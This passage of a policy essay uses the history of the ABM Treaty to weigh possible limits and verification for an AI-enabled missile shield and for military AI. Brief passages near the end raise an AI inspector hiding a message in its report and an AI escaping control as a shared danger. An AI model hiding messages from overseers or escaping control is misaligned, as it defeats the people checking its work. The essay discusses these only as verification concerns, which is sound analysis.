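An agreement between the leader and the rival would need terms that both could check and reasons for both to keep them. Washington and Moscow worked on that problem for thirty years under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Their experience is the best available guide to what an agreement on an AI-enabled shield could achieve, although much of that experience depended on hardware large enough for satellites to photograph.

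### Limits on defence can make limits on offence possible

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) banned the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole countries against ballistic missiles. Each side could have one site around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972, along with an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers for five years. In 1974 the two governments cut the limit to one site each. The Soviets kept the site around Moscow, and the Americans kept the one around the silos at Grand Forks, North Dakota.

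A government can more easily accept a limit on its warheads if its enemy's missile shield is also limited. Suppose a government wants 100 warheads to land after an enemy's first strike, and one in five of its warheads would survive that strike. It needs 500 warheads if the enemy has no shield and 1,000 if the enemy's shield can stop 100. Each additional warhead the shield can stop adds five to the number it needs. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. On these assumptions, a government could accept that ceiling as long as the enemy's shield could stop no more than 210 warheads.

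American negotiators also wanted the limits on defenses to depend on limits on offensive weapons. The ABM Treaty obliged both sides to keep negotiating offensive limits. In a statement reproduced in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), the US delegation warned that failure to agree on fuller limits within five years could be grounds for withdrawing. The two countries did not sign the next treaty limiting offensive weapons until 1979, and the US Senate never approved it, but the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty.

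Later agreements show that cuts in offensive weapons do not always require limits on defences. In May 2002, three weeks before the ABM Treaty ended, Presidents Bush and Putin agreed to reduce their countries' deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each. In the preamble of the *New START Treaty*, signed in 2010, the two countries recognised that offensive and defensive arms are related and that the relationship will matter more as arsenals shrink. But the preamble is not binding, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, points out. The treaty's only restriction on missile defence was a ban on converting launchers between offensive missiles and interceptors.

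Russia could accept those cuts because the American defence was too small to threaten its ability to retaliate. An AI-enabled shield that could stop a few hundred warheads would threaten that ability, so this lesson applies more strongly to such a shield than to the defences of the past twenty years.

A limit on interceptors is harder to agree among three countries. If 20% of China's roughly 600 warheads survived a first strike, it would have 120 left. China could tolerate a shield that stopped 20 of them if it wanted 100 to land, or one that stopped 100 if it thought 20 were enough. A limit that satisfied Russia could therefore allow a shield that stopped more warheads than China could tolerate.

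No such bargain is under negotiation. New START expired in February 2026. It had already been extended by five years, the only extension its terms allowed, according to the US Department of Defense. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months ended, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the two governments were not talking, and that Washington had passed over Moscow's offer to keep the main limits because it wanted a better agreement that included China. In September the Kremlin said talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday", according to DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*.

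Russia and China still link offence with defence. In May 2026 they issued a statement criticising Washington for letting the treaty lapse and calling Golden Dome, the planned American shield, a threat to strategic stability, GDN Online reported. The South China Morning Post quotes their warning of "serious negative consequences for international security". At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no date and announced no arms-control talks. China has consistently refused three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. An American offer to limit interceptors would address part of that objection but would mean giving up much of Golden Dome.

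### Slow, visible components give warning

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted radars as well as interceptors, so that neither side could prepare everything else for a nationwide defence and add the interceptors at the last moment. A factory can make interceptors out of sight, and crews can install them fairly quickly, whereas the large radars of the 1970s took years to build and satellites could watch the work. The treaty banned providing a "base" for a nationwide defence, and the State Department's analysis says that this ban could cover even radars built for other purposes. New early-warning radars had to stand at the edge of the country and face outward. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* explains that this rule was meant to keep them from helping to defend the interior.

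The negotiators also defined a large radar numerically, by multiplying its average power in watts by the area of its antenna in square metres. They limited most new phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, to a product of three million. A radar emitting 30 kilowatts from a 100-square-metre antenna would be exactly at the limit. Radars for tracking objects in space were exempt.

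In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory. The Soviets said it was for tracking spacecraft. The Reagan administration called it a violation, and in 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it was. The Soviets had apparently chosen the site because it was cheaper than building on the remote north-eastern coast. They agreed to dismantle the unfinished radar.

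The treaty's rules partly worked, because the United States saw the radar years before it could have operated. But seeing the radar did not establish its purpose, which remained in dispute for six years.

Interceptors in orbit would give at least as much warning as radars did, because other countries can count the launches and the satellites, but software gives almost none. Data centres pose the same problem as the Krasnoyarsk radar, because a photograph shows the cooling equipment and power lines but not whether the chips are being used to design medicines or to train software to tell warheads from decoys.

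AI could also make large radars less important. If it can combine data from many small sensors on ordinary satellites, a country might have the base for a nationwide defence without building anything that looks like one. A new treaty would then have to rely much more on limiting interceptors.

A numerical limit on computing power would also become outdated sooner than the limit on radars. A radar's power and antenna size indicated much the same capability in 2002 as in 1972. But suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed to train an equally capable AI to a third of the previous year's amount, every year. After three years, training would take one twenty-seventh as much computing, so a limit that once covered only the most powerful systems would need to fall by the same factor to keep covering systems that capable.

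### Rules must anticipate unknown technology

The ABM Treaty's negotiators knew that someone might invent a missile defence without interceptors, such as a laser. In Agreed Statement D, the two sides said they would discuss specific limits on any systems "based on other physical principles" that appeared. That sentence caused a long dispute after Reagan proposed his missile shield. In October 1985, The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts* printed it beside Article V, which banned developing, testing or deploying space-based defences.

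Under the traditional, narrow reading, Article V covered every kind of space-based defence, including lasers. Statement D applied only to new technology at the fixed land sites where the treaty allowed a defence. In 1985 the Reagan administration adopted a broad reading based on Article II, which described a missile-defence system as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. The administration's lawyers argued that the rest of the treaty covered only those components, so Article V did not stop the United States from developing and testing a laser in space. They said Statement D required an agreement only before deployment.

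The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, rejected the broad reading, as did Senator Sam Nunn after studying the ratification record. The administration said it would keep to the narrow reading in practice, and the Clinton administration formally returned to it in 1993. Three words in a definition had put the ban on space weapons in doubt, although nobody had built the weapons.

The old wording would cover some AI-designed weapons quite well. An interceptor that destroys a warhead by colliding with it counts as an interceptor whether a person or an AI designed it. Another agreed statement banned interceptors with more than one independently guided warhead, which would rule out the missiles with ten kill vehicles that made a ground-based shield look cheap.

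The ABM Treaty limited the number of interceptors each side could deploy but not their reliability, and Article VII allowed both sides to modernise. At today's rate of four shots per warhead, 100 interceptors can engage 25 warheads. If AI made them reliable enough to need only one shot each, the same 100 could engage 100 warheads within the limit. A new treaty could avoid this problem by setting its limit on the assumption that every interceptor would destroy a warhead. A clause like Statement D would still be useful for unforeseen inventions, provided it banned testing them until the two sides agreed on terms.

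### Research is hard to confine

At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed halving their strategic arsenals within five years and eliminating ballistic missiles within ten. Gorbachev insisted that the United States confine work on its missile-defence shield to laboratories during those ten years. Reagan thought this would end the programme, and the summit ended without an agreement.

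The two governments also had no agreed definition of a laboratory. An engineer can study a laser indoors, but can't find out there whether it will track a rocket from orbit. Gorbachev's demand that the Americans confine their research to laboratories would therefore have let them study a weapon but not confirm that it worked, which is a sensible limit on missile defence. The Soviets later stopped insisting on this limit, and the two countries agreed without it to eliminate intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and to make large cuts in strategic weapons in 1991.

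The line would restrict AI research much less, because a company trains, tests and improves a model inside a data centre, so nearly all of the work would count as laboratory work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to check limits on such research, but warns that publishing these methods could also help people evade them.

Restricting flight tests looks more promising. In 1972 the US delegation listed events that would show a missile was being tested as an interceptor, such as a flight against a target that followed the path of a strategic missile. Other countries can watch such tests. A government would need 29 successes in a row before relying on its interceptors. If a treaty allowed two tests a year, that would take more than 14 years, however good the government's AI was. The government could still deploy untested interceptors, as the United States has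 done, but it would have less reason to trust them in a first strike.

### Boundaries between permitted and forbidden defences erode

The ABM Treaty restricted defences against strategic missiles and left each side free to defend its troops against shorter-range ones. By the 1990s the two kinds of defence had begun to overlap. Wikipedia's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* quotes a 1995 joint presidential statement that allowed defences as long as they did not "pose a realistic threat" to the other side's strategic forces. This standard described the aim well, but inspectors had no way to measure whether a defence met it.

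In September 1997 American and Russian officials agreed that a country could deploy interceptors with speeds of up to 3 kilometres a second, provided it did not test them against targets faster than 5 kilometres a second or with a range of more than 3,500 kilometres. They left the status of faster interceptors less settled, but applied the same limits on test targets. They also agreed to ban interceptors in space, even for use against shorter-range missiles. The Clinton administration never sent these agreements to the Senate, and they never came into force.

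An interceptor's speed determines how much territory one site can protect. In five minutes, an interceptor travelling at 3 kilometres a second can reach a target 900 kilometres away. At 4.5 kilometres a second, it can reach 1,350 kilometres and cover more than twice the area. The United States later built a ship-based interceptor with roughly that higher speed to defend against regional missiles. That weapon crossed the old boundary within a generation, and in November 2020 one destroyed a target that imitated an intercontinental missile.

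AI would probably make the distinction between regional and strategic missile defences break down faster. Better software can let an interceptor use data from distant sensors and launch earlier, so a regional defence could become more useful against strategic missiles without looking any different. But software cannot make a rocket fly faster than its engine allows, so limits on interceptors' speed, number and location should last longer than limits based on a system's purpose.

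### A treaty can end at short notice

The ABM Treaty had no expiry date, but either side could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. President Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, citing the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and hostile smaller states, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia said it was no longer bound by START II, the 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. The Russian parliament had approved START II on condition that the ABM Treaty survived. This is the clearest case in which ending limits on defence also ended a limit on offence.

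Russia was in no immediate danger because the United States installed its first new interceptor only in July 2004 and had few of them for years afterwards. The time needed to build interceptors protected Russia better than the six months' notice did.

The same six months' notice would still have some value against an AI-enabled shield that takes three to five years to build. But rivals have usually taken six to eight years or longer to field new weapons in response, so the notice period would need to last one to five years to let them catch up. A leader could also design its interceptors and build the factories while the treaty was in force, and would then need less time to finish the shield after leaving. Limits on factories and launches would help prevent this, but would also burden commercial space companies.

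Six months' notice offers little protection against a lead in software, because the leader can deploy software almost immediately. Six months is also nearly as long as the whole American lead in AI, by Pimpale's estimate.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Under the ABM Treaty, each side checked the other's compliance with its own satellites and other "national technical means", without sending in inspectors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or conceal forbidden activity, and a joint commission dealt with complaints. This method worked because the most important things to monitor were large and outdoors.

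*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) describes a problem with agreements that need closer inspection. Inspectors must see enough to be confident that a state is complying, but what they see may help their own government attack it. A state will sign only if some level of inspection is both thorough enough to deter cheating and limited enough to be safe, and often no such level exists. Iraq restricted inspectors in the 1990s partly because it feared they would expose its leaders and defences to attack.

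Inspection is especially awkward for missile defence. An inspector who examined the software of an American interceptor might confirm that it could not recognise a Russian warhead among decoys, but would also learn which decoys to build.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extend the argument to AI in the Perry World House and RAND collection. They ask whether an inspector can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely the economy and armed forces use it. Nuclear technology serves both purposes, but mostly in a small number of specialised plants, so inspecting a nuclear power station reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces or economy. Military and civilian AI look much alike and are becoming part of almost everything, so inspecting them could expose many other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

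One proposal is an "AI cartel", in which the leading states and companies would agree on standards that make military AI easier to recognise. Military systems might carry cryptographic marks, run on distinct chips and isolated networks, or produce explanations of their decisions that people can check. Members would audit one another and supply advanced military AI only to countries that followed the rules.

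Rockets provide a historical precedent. In the early 1960s, the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s, missiles were in remote underground silos while space rockets stood on open pads, because armies wanted to protect their missiles and space agencies wanted to lift heavy loads. This difference made missiles easier to count, although nobody had planned it for that purpose.

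Companies might join for commercial reasons. Governments are large customers and can refuse to buy from firms that break the rules. American chemical companies accepted an international ban on chemical weapons partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them an estimated $600 million a year.

Vaynman and Volpe expect the cartel to work only if cheating brings a limited advantage, no member can keep a secret lead for long, and being first to AGI does not let a state disarm its rivals. They assume that the United States and China will reach major advances at about the same time. An AI-enabled shield strong enough to tempt its owner to strike first would break these conditions, so the cartel is least likely to survive when a rival would need it most. A mark on a military system also does not show whether the system protects silos or cities.

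Pimpale's more direct answer to the problem of secrets is to let AI do the inspecting. An AI inspector could examine secret files, report only whether it had found a violation and then have its memory erased. The two countries would still have to agree on whose AI to use. The rival would suspect an inspector the leader had built, while the rival's own AI might not be good enough to notice a well-hidden violation. The leader would also have to be sure that the inspector's report did not contain a hidden message.

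### What a leader gains by signing

The state that is ahead may see no reason to accept inspection. Pimpale writes, "The leading party has no real incentive to constrain itself." He is describing a treaty that covers only AI, at a time when rivals are doing little damage to each other's programmes. Once mutual sabotage does enough damage, he thinks the leader might agree to slow down if the rival agreed to stop the sabotage.

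The United States accepted limits in 1972 although it was generally ahead in missile-defence technology. It had several reasons:

- The Soviet Union was adding offensive missiles quickly, and the accompanying agreement froze the number of launchers.
- American officials doubted that a nationwide defence would work well enough to justify its cost.
- Congress might not have paid for one. In August 1969 the Senate split evenly over the Safeguard system, and the vice president had to cast the deciding vote.

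The United States also kept its lead in multiple warheads, which neither agreement limited. So the leading country did sign, but it gave up an advantage it might never have been able to use and got something in return. This is evidence against the claim that leading countries never accept limits, but consistent with Pimpale's narrower version, which excludes concessions on other subjects.

He also thinks that the side in the lead will bargain based on the strength it expects to have later. If its lead is growing, it will demand more than the present gap seems to justify, such as access to minerals and markets or a larger share of resources in space. In 1972 the US government expected to gain little by waiting. It may be in a similar position with Golden Dome, because the program's funding is uncertain and the president's party lost control of Congress in November 2026. The broader American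 lead in AI is different because private companies are paying for much of it and expect to profit.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating at the expense of safety. The countries tend to accelerate when the benefit of being first exceeds the danger they see in accelerating. When the danger seems greater than the benefit, they may still race, but an agreement on restraint becomes more stable.

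In an example with invented numbers, being first to AGI is worth 10 to either of two countries, and being second is worth 4. Each has an even chance of being first if both race or neither does, but a country that races alone has an 80 per cent chance. If a country that raced gets there first, both suffer damage D because its AGI is less safe.

| Damage from haste (D) | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Best choice |
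|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 4.4 | 6.0 | Race, whatever the other does |
| 5 | 7.0 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 | Do whatever the other does |
| 10 | 7.0 | 0.8 | −2.8 | −3.0 | Hold back, whatever the other does |

When D is 1, both countries race and each gets 6 instead of the 7 it would get if both held back. An agreement to hold back would need strong enforcement, because each country could gain by breaking it. When D is 5, each country will hold back if it has enough evidence that the other is doing the same. With these numbers, this is true for any D between 2.25 and 9. Inspection is most useful in this range, because reassurance can replace much of the punishment that an agreement would otherwise need.

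Root's RAND model is less encouraging. In it, repeated play makes competition between the United States and China worse, as do the prospect of a "wonder weapon" and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. In many other games, repetition helps players cooperate because each can punish the other later for cheating. One plausible reason for the difference is that a breakthrough could leave the injured side unable to punish the cheater. That leaves shared dangers as the model's main basis for cooperation.

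A treaty on AI accidents is easier to imagine than one on missile shields, because an AI that escapes control threatens both countries, whereas a shield threatens mainly the rival of the country that builds it. The leading country would accept limits on its shield only if it feared the rival's response, or if the rival offered to limit something the leading country feared.

### What inspectors could check

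*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds the cost of inspection to a model of a pause in advanced AI. An agreement can hold if the monitoring needed to deter secret work costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Secrets exposed by inspection would reasonably count as part of that cost.

Monitoring must improve over the course of a pause because chips keep improving. Suppose a secret project started at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to catch up with the most advanced AI of that time. If the computing power available to such a project doubles every year, one started a year into the pause would need six months, and one started after two years would need three. If the other side takes five months to detect and respond to a violation, the agreement becomes unsafe after about 15 months. In Gan's own example, cooperation can last for 18.9 months. A longer agreement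 would need to restrict the supply of chips or make detection faster.

Gan also offers some reassurance to a leading country that is considering an agreement to pause. A country that is behind advances partly by copying, and it has less to copy as it catches up. If the leading country paused, it would therefore stay ahead for longer than one would expect from the size of its lead.

Most current verification proposals focus on computing power. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sorts the measures in eight proposed international AI agreements. One of these proposals lists up to a hundred measures, including satellite surveillance with visible and infrared cameras. Many of the more ambitious measures are not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that international proposals depend on tools that are not yet good enough for governments to rely on, such as meters built into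 chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules.

Even working tools of this kind would mostly show how much computing a country used for training, not what its armed forces later did with the trained model. Running a finished model also takes much less computing than training it, so a military could use one in a data centre too small to attract attention.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) deals directly with military systems and proposes that several countries verify compliance together. They would first agree which parts of a system inspectors may see, possibly including model weights, code, training data and logs. The paper also proposes monitoring the computing power that participating countries use to develop military AI. It suggests that computing power may be a better guide to danger in military systems than in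 AI generally, but presents this as a hypothesis for researchers to test.

| What a treaty could limit | How a rival could check | Would it cover military uses of AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptors in orbit | Count launches and satellites | Yes, for missile defence |
| Flight tests of interceptors | Watch with radars and infrared satellites | Yes, for missile defence |
| Large training runs | Monitor chips, electricity use and data centres | Only indirectly |
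| Military AI systems | Inspect agreed parts of the weights, code, data and logs | Yes, but with the greatest risk to secrets |
| Software repairs and hidden flaws | No reliable method | No |

The first two rows are the most practical for an AI-enabled shield, and neither requires inspecting AI. A treaty could limit the weapon that AI helped build without restricting the AI itself. Such a treaty would not restrict better methods of finding submarines or attacking command networks, and these could make even a small permitted shield more dangerous.

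American and Chinese leaders have so far agreed only on much looser measures. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). After the Shenzhen meeting in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work.

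If the understanding on human control covers defensive weapons, it could restrict an orbital missile shield more than the parties intended. According to Lair and colleagues' figures, waiting another 30 seconds for a person to approve the shot could more than double the number of interceptors needed. A rival also could not easily check from outside whether a person was really making the decision.
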